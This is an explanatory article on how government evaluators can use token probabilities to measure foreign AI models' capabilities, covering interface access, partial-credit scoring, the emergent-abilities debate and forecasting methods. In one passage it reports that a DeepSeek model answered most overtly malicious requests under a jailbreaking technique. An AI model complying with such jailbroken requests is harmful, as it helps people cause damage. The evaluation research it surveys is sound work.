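# Token probabilities as evidence of a foreign AI model's capabilities

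## What token probabilities are and when a foreign evaluator can see them

Token probabilities are the probabilities that a language model gives to every token in its vocabulary of coming next in a text. Tokens are the units in which the model reads text, and are often words or parts of words. At each position, the model computes these probabilities, then software picks one token, appends it and repeats the process. A person using a chatbot sees only the tokens picked. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities learns how likely the model was to write something else, and so gets more information from each query.

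Governments have a use for token probabilities because they now evaluate one another's AI models. In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this work. It tested a series of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has since been renamed. Its remit includes assessing the capabilities of "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Such a body wants to know what a foreign model can do, including what its developer has not advertised. Token probabilities can help only if the evaluator can obtain them, which depends largely on who runs the computers that host the model.

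### From logits to probabilities

The last step of a language model's computation produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

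Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which divides each logit. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unaltered distribution.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and must complete "The capital of Australia is". Its logits are 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Perth". The exponentials of these logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

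| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Log-probability (T = 1) | Probability (T = 2) | Probability (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 0.506 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 0.307 | 0.117 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.090 | −2.408 | 0.186 | 0.016 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and a temperature below 1 sharpens it, but neither changes how the tokens rank by probability. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "Canberra" every time.

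A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certainty and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. At T = 1 the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits, as the table shows. The probabilities do not determine the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. An unknown temperature adds a second ambiguity. Probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 could come from logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 2 or from logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 at a temperature of 1. An evaluator has to know whether an interface reports probabilities from before or after the temperature adjustment, since interfaces differ.

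Most answers run to more than one token. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole string y₁, …, yₘ after a prompt x:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

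A long string has a tiny probability even when the model gives every token in it a high probability. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of less than one in a billion, so an evaluator could sample for years without seeing that exact text. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that the model answers correctly.

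### What an interface may return

Developers give outsiders access to a model through an interface, a set of rules for what a program may send to the server and what comes back. The most restrictive kind returns only text, which is called sampled access. An evaluator must then estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the toy model happens to write "Sydney", the evaluator can record only that the answer was wrong.

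Some interfaces also return the log-probability of each generated token. The evaluator can then see that "Sydney" had a probability of 0.245, so most of the probability went to other tokens, but not which ones. Other interfaces also list the most probable alternatives at each position. With the top two listed, "Canberra" appears at 0.665, which shows that the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the one it generated. Such a list is often enough for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. A token missing from the list is at most as probable as the last token on it.

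Lists of alternatives work less well for longer answers, because each list shows only what could follow the text the model has already generated. Once a generated token differs from the correct answer, the later lists apply to a different sentence. If the interface lets the evaluator write the opening of the model's reply, the evaluator can supply the correct answer one token at a time and find the next token's probability in each list. This takes one query per token and works until a correct token is missing from the list.

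Scoring access removes this difficulty. The evaluator supplies a text, and the server returns the probability that the model gives each token, even if the model would never have written that text. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, used scoring to study how AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) respond to untrustworthy information. They fixed the correct action as a string, such as the name of an email tool, and computed the model's support for it by adding up the log-odds of its tokens. A false lead lowered that support by an average of 2.08 when the prompt marked its source as trusted and 1.10 when marked as untrusted. Switching the label changed the action in the generated text in only 5.4% of cases, so an evaluator who could see only the text would have missed most of the effect.

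Full logits give an evaluator the most information about token probabilities. They include a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the evaluator can recompute the distribution at any temperature and compare two models across the whole vocabulary. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold these scores. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders can work out a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities it returns.

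### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

Token probabilities mean different things depending on which version of a model produced them. A base model has only been pretrained to predict a very large body of text, so its probabilities are forecasts of how a document will continue. Developers then train it further, for example by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or refuses certain requests. The probabilities of this post-trained model describe how an assistant is likely to reply. Commercial services usually offer only post-trained models, while developers who publish their models sometimes release both versions.

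A post-trained model may give a correct answer a low probability because its training favours refusing or a different style of reply. Refusal training varies a good deal between developers. NIST (2025) reported that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. A low probability on a dangerous answer is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge when the model refuses readily.

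Reasoning adds a further complication. Many current models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the probability of the answer then depends on the chain that came before it. The overall probability of an answer a is an average over all the chains r that the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Suppose a model finds the right method in 30% of its chains of thought and then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98. In the other 70% it uses the wrong one and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02. The overall probability is about 0.31, but a single query shows either 0.98 or 0.02, so the evaluator has to sample many chains to estimate the average. Token probabilities therefore save less work than they do for a model that answers immediately.

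When the developer shows the model's reasoning, the evaluator can see which chain of reasoning led to the final answer's log-probability, and can feed the same chain back to test variations on the answer. Some developers hide the reasoning or show only a summary, in which case the log-probability depends on text the evaluator has not seen. If the evaluator instead scores a supplied answer with no reasoning before it, the score measures how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning first.

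### Who runs the server

A foreign evaluator may be in any of three situations. In the best one, the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), and the evaluator downloads them and runs the model on its own machines. The evaluator can then read every logit, set the temperature, score any text and keep the model's reasoning. But it might also run the model incorrectly, and a wrong setting or faulty prompt format can make a strong model look weak.

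The evaluator may instead query a third party, such as a cloud company that hosts the published weights. The host has less reason than the developer to misrepresent the model. But it decides which numbers the interface returns, and it may have compressed the weights to save money, which shifts the probabilities slightly. An evaluator who doubts the host can download the same weights, run them and compare the results. This isn't possible when the host serves a closed model under licence from the developer.

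In the third case, the weights are secret and outsiders can use the model only through the rival's own server. The evaluator sees only what the rival's interface returns, and the rival has a stake in the results and could alter the probabilities. The rival can also see the questions and may be able to guess who is asking them.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

In most American evaluations, the evaluator has had access to the model's weights. CAISI's September 2025 study covered three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It ran the weights locally rather than using the vendors' interfaces, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

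CAISI did the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud processors it rented itself, with the temperature and other settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark results to rule out a configuration error. It concluded that V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had matched American systems that were only about two months old, and this discrepancy is a good reason for a government to run its own tests.

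CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the arrangements. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. It did not use the Chinese developers' interfaces or third-party hosts of their models, and it cautioned that tests run through those services might give different results. CAISI accessed the American models in the comparison through cloud interfaces instead of running them itself, with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests.

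CAISI thus could have read every token probability of the Chinese models, but its published accounts of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not mention them. The results are success rates, such as the share of questions answered correctly or of software tests passed. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. This formula also gives the probability of the first token in a two-token softmax with logits θ and δ, but CAISI estimated its probabilities from records of which tasks each model solved, not from the models' token probabilities. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to ask GLM-5.2 for its confidence as a percentage, but that figure is generated text, not a token probability.

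The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of this. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the probability of the correct letter would be easy to record. ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, allows up to 300 messages per task and has no single correct string to score. A comparison based on token probabilities would also have required them from the American models, through interfaces that CAISI did not run.

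Two releases in the summer of 2026 show how quickly evaluators can find themselves without public weights to test. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. They ran only a selective set of cyber evaluations, which CAISI attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". TechInformed reported that the overall estimate of the model's cyber capability relied on ExploitBench alone and so had a wider margin of error. AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the fuller tests it had given GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once Moonshot published the weights, which Moonshot has since done.

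Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer with the same worry about a stronger model could decide never to publish the weights, and developers are most likely to withhold the models that a foreign government most wants to measure.

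### Access in late 2026

An evaluator without the weights can see only the token probabilities that the developer's interface returns, and interfaces have tended to return little for the most capable systems. In mid-2025 OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens per position for its ordinary chat models and none for its reasoning models. Anthropic's returned none at all, and DeepSeek's own service rejected requests for them from its reasoning model. Developers change these limits with new releases, so an evaluator has to check each model separately. Researchers who need token probabilities often use models with published weights. Liao and colleagues ran their scoring experiments on open-weight models and instead tested two closed OpenAI models by having them choose between given options.

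Developers may give more access to evaluators they invite. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the output. Grey-box access opens a limited part of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them. They class access to log-probabilities as grey-box, along with permission to view logits or to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. They class access to the raw text of a model's reasoning as black-box.

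The taxonomy, published in January 2026, responds to a gap in European rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without spelling out what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match each to a standard named in the Code:

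| Level | Standard in the Code | Model access at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries and text output, including visible reasoning and versions without refusal training |
| AL2 | State of the art | AL1 plus log-probabilities, control over sampling and fine-tuning |
| AL3 | More innovative | AL2 plus full logits, activations and gradients |

On this reading, a signatory could meet the minimum without disclosing any probabilities. The authors place log-probabilities at the second level because OpenAI had already let outside evaluators see them in 2023, and they consider that level "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They also expect log-probabilities to partly make up for evaluators' limited time by reducing the number of samples needed. The mapping is their interpretation of the Code, based on public information about what companies have provided.

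The scheme assumes that the developer wants the evaluation to succeed, but an agency studying a rival state's model may not have the developer's cooperation. If the weights are published, the agency can read the logits, activations and gradients on its own machines without the developer's help, which gives it most of the model access that AL3 describes. It still lacks information about the training data, the developer's internal test results and the safeguards around the deployed service, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate kind of access. If the model is closed, the agency may have only an ordinary customer's account.

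## Giving partial credit for near-misses

A right-or-wrong test treats all wrong answers alike. Its strictest form is exact match, which gives a model 1 point if its output is identical to the correct string and 0 otherwise. A graded score instead uses the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, even if the model wrote something else. For example, the toy model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.665 as the capital of Australia. If it writes "Sydney", it gets 0 under exact match but 0.665 under a graded score, or −0.408 if the evaluator uses log-probabilities.

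The two kinds of score differ most on long answers. Suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of p, provided that the tokens before it are correct. By the chain rule, the model writes the whole answer with probability p^L, and the answer's log-probability is L × ln p. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability per token (p) | Chance of an exact match (p^10) | Log-probability of the answer |
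|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000006 | −12.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | −3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | −1.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match rate. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32.

This matters when a rival's model scores zero on a dangerous task. On a test of 100 such questions, a model at p = 0.5 would score zero about nine times in ten, and a model at p = 0.3 would do so almost every time, so the test can't distinguish them. Suppose four successive models from one developer have the four values of p in the table. Their exact-match results would be about 0%, 0%, 3% and 35%, while the log-probability would rise with every model. A government that watched only the exact-match results would have one generation's warning before the jump to 35%, and only if it took the 3% score seriously.

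### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that partial credit can reveal hidden progress comes from a dispute about sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models couldn't predict it. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

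The probability p of the correct token tends to rise smoothly as models grow. If a test requires L correct tokens in a row, the success rate is about p^L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply, more sharply for longer answers. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L × (1 − p), which falls gradually over the same range.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger. The improvement became smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the correct answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better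 than chance, so part of the jump had come from tests too small to register rare successes. An evaluator who sees only text could repeat both checks, because neither uses token probabilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that at most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 point if the correct option is the most probable and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created a jump in a set of image-compressing networks, which improved smoothly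 by average error but seemed to acquire a sudden ability when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a cutoff.

Critics accepted much of this but disputed its implications. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the exact answer is what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Koyejo later told Quanta Magazine, for *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that the new metrics measure how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Wei also wrote that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match results, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Some jumps also remained under the new metrics. On a task of transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the trend in loss on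 the correct answer had a large kink.

Other researchers have pointed to the same gap. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remained unpredictable because the paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show a jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves said they were not ruling out genuine emergence.

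Wei's condition is the part of the dispute that matters to an evaluator. A weak model's graded score is of little use as a warning unless it helps predict when a stronger model will get the answer right.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy stays hard to predict

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests has proved difficult to forecast, although these tests seem to meet that condition most easily because the correct answer is short and fixed. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the reason in the calculation that turns log-probabilities into accuracy (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). They ran five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family, and repeated this after every step of the conversion.

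The conversion starts from the log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Exponentiating the log-probability gives the probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations do not change, but the probabilities of very unlikely answers all end up close to zero.

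The evaluator then divides the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the listed options. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the evaluator awards a point if the correct option has the largest share, and this weakened the correlations again. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy weakened them little further, but could not restore them to their strength before the division. So a continuous score can remove the appearance of a jump, as in the earlier result on LaMDA, and still be hard to predict. The correlations weakened in this order in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark and model family tested, depending on the measure of correlation.

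The information disappears because every score after the division depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Consider two models answering a question with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −2.30 | −1.20 |
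| Correct option's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option three times as much probability as the smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong because it gives one wrong option even more. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it all falls on one.

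These shifts do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, so a benchmark average is weak evidence about any particular question. The researchers found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as training compute grows, which suggests that each could be forecast separately. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who wants to forecast accuracy should at least record the log-probability of every option.

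### Forecasting benchmark results

Several groups have since tried to do what Wei had not seen done. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first predicted a model's loss on the correct answers from its size and amount of training data, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted both steps on 16 small models, which together took 1% as much compute to train as the two models they wanted to forecast. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the true accuracy. On four others, they missed by 6.9 points on average. For ARC-Challenge, they predicted 51.5% and 52.7%, but the models scored 61.9% and 63.8%.

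Part of the error came from predicting the loss. When the researchers used the larger models' actual loss on the correct answers, the average relative error fell from about 6% to less than 4%. An evaluator with scoring access can measure that loss for a rival's existing model, but has to predict it for the next one.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got better predictions of accuracy by leaving out the graded score. Using 130 training runs at Apple, they predicted accuracy directly from training compute with an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for two-step methods. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next. This result gives a developer planning its own training runs a good reason to avoid the two-step method, but the reason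 is weaker for a foreign evaluator, who may not know how much compute the rival used. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their method does not apply to a series of models that all score zero.

Written solutions are closer to the tasks that worry governments. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each of the eight sizes of Pythia, an open model family, gave to reference solutions to mathematics problems. It then fitted a curve from that probability to the chance that a model solves a problem in k attempts. The curve's coefficients were stable when fitted to models with up to about 100,000 times less training compute than the target, whereas curves based on training compute needed models with at most a few hundred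 times less. This stability didn't produce better forecasts, however. All three methods in the paper predicted the largest model's performance about equally well, and the one based on reference solutions did slightly worse when the model had many attempts.

All of these studies compared models within one family at a time. An intelligence agency would often want to compare models from different developers, and the plain log-probability of a reference solution does badly at this. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. It ranked each group by the models' loss on reference solutions and compared this with a ranking from more than a thousand attempts per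 problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the loss scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. A graded score ought to help with these models, because exact match can hardly separate them.

Richer statistics from the same token probabilities may work better. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fed solutions written by strong "expert" models to 18 reasoning models. At each token, they recorded measures such as the rank of the expert's token and the spread of the model's distribution. Ten such measures, each with eight ways of weighting the tokens, gave 80 statistics. A formula fitted to known results on four benchmarks ranked the models on two unseen ones with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for a weighted loss on the expert solutions.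 The best single statistic reached 0.54 and tended to be a measure of whether the model's first choice matched the expert's on rare tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) applies a similar idea to forecasts during training, using a predictor whose input is individual token probabilities instead of their average.

The 0.81 is encouraging, but the models in that test ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, so they differed far more in ability than the models in the near-zero groups. Patel and colleagues also leave open whether the method works for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which use only part of their network for each token. Some of the statistics require the full probability distribution over the vocabulary, which a closed service is unlikely to return.

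van Adrichem and colleagues propose a way to measure near-misses that works without token probabilities. They put part of a reference solution in the prompt, ask the model to finish the problem, and vary how much of the solution they reveal. Models that score near zero unaided begin to succeed as the hints grow, and the better ones generally need less help. On AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five unaided ones. The researchers also fitted a joint curve over model size and amount of help, and used it to forecast how the largest model in a family would do with no hints. Across several families and three benchmarks their median error was 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for a curve fitted to unaided scores alone.

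An evaluator could give part of a solution as a hint to a closed model that returns only text. But this would send that part to the rival's server, and measuring the probability that a model there assigns to a correct solution would require sending all of it. The evaluator may not want to reveal even part of a solution for questions about weapons or for tests it plans to reuse.

### Cases where the score misleads

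A question may have several correct answers that differ only in wording. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "four" 0.3 and "The answer is 4" 0.2, an evaluator who scores only the first will report 0.4 for a model that is right at least 90% of the time. The evaluator can instead list the acceptable wordings and add up their probabilities, without counting the same output twice. The probability of "4" includes every output that begins with "4", such as "4 apples" or "42", so the evaluator must also score the token that ends the answer. The evaluator can also show the model a few worked examples, so that it uses the expected wording. Neither method helps much with a proof or a computer program, which can be written correctly in too many ways to list.

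An answer's total log-probability falls with every token, so long answers score lower regardless of the model's ability. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing by length. Bhagia and colleagues divide by the number of bytes, as does *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), because models split text into tokens differently and per-token averages would not be comparable between them.

An average log-probability can hide a model's failure at the step that matters. In a 200-token solution, for example, one model might give 199 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one, the key idea, 0.001, for an average log-probability of −0.045 per token. A second model might give every token 0.95 because it would use slightly different words throughout, for an average of −0.051. The first model scores higher even though it almost never finds the idea, while the second may solve the problem nearly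 every time. During scoring, the model also sees the expert's text up to each token, so it gets credit for following the key idea after the expert has supplied it. The per-token probabilities are therefore worth inspecting individually, especially where the solution takes an unexpected turn.

A high probability may come partly from the format of the question. A weak model that doesn't usually reply with a letter may give "C" a probability of 0.001. Once it has learned to answer with one of the four letters, it can give each of them 0.25. The log-probability of the correct letter then rises from −6.9 to −1.4, even though the model is no better at the subject. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the correct option with the wrong ones, though this brings back the noise that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe. The evaluator can also check how probable the same answer is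 after an unrelated question.

The answer format can also hide a model's knowledge. Bhagia and colleagues scored the full text of each option because they found that models can answer with a letter only once they reach several billion parameters. With letter answers, their smaller models would have appeared not to know facts that they could partly recognise when the answers were written out.

### Models that reason before answering

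To give partial credit to a model that reasons before it answers, the evaluator lets it reason, stops it where the reasoning ends, and then scores the correct answer in place of whatever the model would have written next. It repeats this with n independently sampled chains r₁, …, rₙ and averages the results:

P(a | x) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ P(a | x, rᵢ)

Here x is the question and a is the correct answer. The evaluator has to average the probabilities, not their logarithms. In the earlier example, where the model finds the right method in 30% of its chains, the average probability was 0.31. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.06, because the chains that are confident in a wrong answer pull the average down sharply.

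Scoring the probability of the correct answer often adds little to right-or-wrong scoring, because by the end of a chain of reasoning the model has usually settled on an answer and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The main benefit is some statistical precision when the model is undecided. A model that pursues the wrong method for ten pages gets almost no credit, even if it came close to choosing the right one on the first page. To detect that near-miss, the evaluator has to examine the reasoning itself, for example by scoring an expert's solution, as Patel and colleagues do. But an expert's solution may differ from the way the model normally reasons, so a low score can reflect a difference in style rather than a lack of ability.

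If the developer hides the reasoning, the evaluator cannot send it back to the server and measure the probability of the correct answer after it. Some services might still return the log-probabilities of the final answer. When that answer is right, they show how much probability the model gave it after the hidden reasoning. When it is wrong, the correct answer may not appear among the listed alternatives. The evaluator then learns only that the model ranked other answers higher, and can't tell a slip in the last line from a failure to understand the problem. Using a summary of the reasoning doesn't solve this, since the model's probabilities after the summary may differ from those after the original reasoning.

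That leaves two measurements. The evaluator can ask the question many times and count the correct answers, which measures the right ability but gives no partial credit. Or it can score the answer's probability without letting the model reason first. This gives partial credit, but for a different and usually weaker ability.

### From "near-miss now" to "capable soon"

Suppose an agency finds that a rival's model scores zero on a dangerous task but assigns much higher probability to the correct answers than its predecessor did. Concluding from this that the rival's next model, or the one after, will succeed requires several premises, any of which could be false.

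The agency first has to assume that the higher score reflects progress on the task itself, but the model may instead have learned the answer format or the style of the reference solutions. The best reason for doubt is that van Adrichem and colleagues found that models with a lower loss on the solutions to Humanity's Last Exam were no better at answering its questions. This is less of a concern when the agency compares successive models from one developer on several differently worded tests, because a change of format or style is then less likely to explain the whole gain.

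It also has to assume that the trend will continue. Two models give only two points, which many different curves would fit. Trends can be unreliable even with more data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks as loss on general text fell. On the others, performance was noisy, reversed direction, showed no trend or improved suddenly. These were benchmark scores, and a better metric would make some of them more predictable, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it would not do so for all of them. A rival may also change how it trains its models from one to the next. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every size. A developer that added code and mathematics data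 would depart from its old trend, and one that improved its post-training might too.

Even if the probability of the correct answer rises, the model may not get more questions right. On a multiple-choice test, the probability of a wrong option may rise faster. In a long solution, the model may assign higher probability to every step except the one it can't find. The error can also go the other way, as in Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for ARC-Challenge, which were based on smaller related models and were about 10 points too low.

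Success on test questions must then carry over to the real task, which may take hundreds of steps and have no fixed answer to score. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly, so someone who measures the height can predict success. But many real tasks are chains of smaller ones where a single mistake can ruin the result, and people often don't know how to divide a task into parts until they have solved it. An agency can score the exploit code for a known software flaw token by token, but it has no reference code to score for an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

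Saying "soon" also requires an estimate of when the rival will train a better model, which depends on its chips, money and plans. Token probabilities don't measure any of these. They can show how quickly the success rate may rise as a model improves. In the ten-token example, going from 3% to 35% takes no more improvement per token than going from 0.1% to 3%. A rival could make that improvement with one new model, or may already have made it with an unreleased one. Because success rates can rise this quickly, a low graded score gives little reason for reassurance, particularly on tasks like those of Du and colleagues, where performance stays at the level of guessing and then rises with little warning.

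## Measuring capability with fewer queries

Besides giving credit for near-misses, token probabilities let an evaluator measure a model's success rate with fewer queries. If the answer is a single token, one query that returns its probability gives the model's exact success rate on that question, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask it repeatedly and count the correct answers.

### Why queries are scarce

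The cost of a query depends mostly on the length of the task. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the developer charged $1.74 per million input tokens, so reading a 500-token multiple-choice question cost less than a tenth of a cent. Tasks that require software tools use far more tokens. CAISI set a weighted budget of a million tokens for each of 285 hacking challenges, and it estimated V4 Pro's overall score on them from a subset of the results.

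Evaluators may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A foreign agency with an ordinary customer account can take longer, but the service limits how many queries the agency can send per minute or per day. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

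Secret questions are harder to replace than money or time. A rival that runs the server can record the questions and train its next model on them, after which a high score no longer shows much about ability. CAISI's results for V4 Pro suggest why an agency would want to protect its questions. The model scored 5 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but 16 points below it on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. The two tests measure different skills, which may explain some of the difference. CAISI had the model's weights, so it could run PortBench without sending the tasks to DeepSeek, as it would have had to do with a closed model.

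### Where the error in a score comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The evaluator wants to know the model's average success rate over the whole pool but can measure it on only n questions. If the model answers question i correctly with probability xᵢ, its score on one attempt is

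sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and εᵢ is the luck of what the model happened to write. The luck averages zero on every question. By the law of total variance, the variance of a score is the variance of its expected value across questions plus the average variance on a given question. A score that is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise has variance x(1 − x), so the mean score over n independent questions has variance

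Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n

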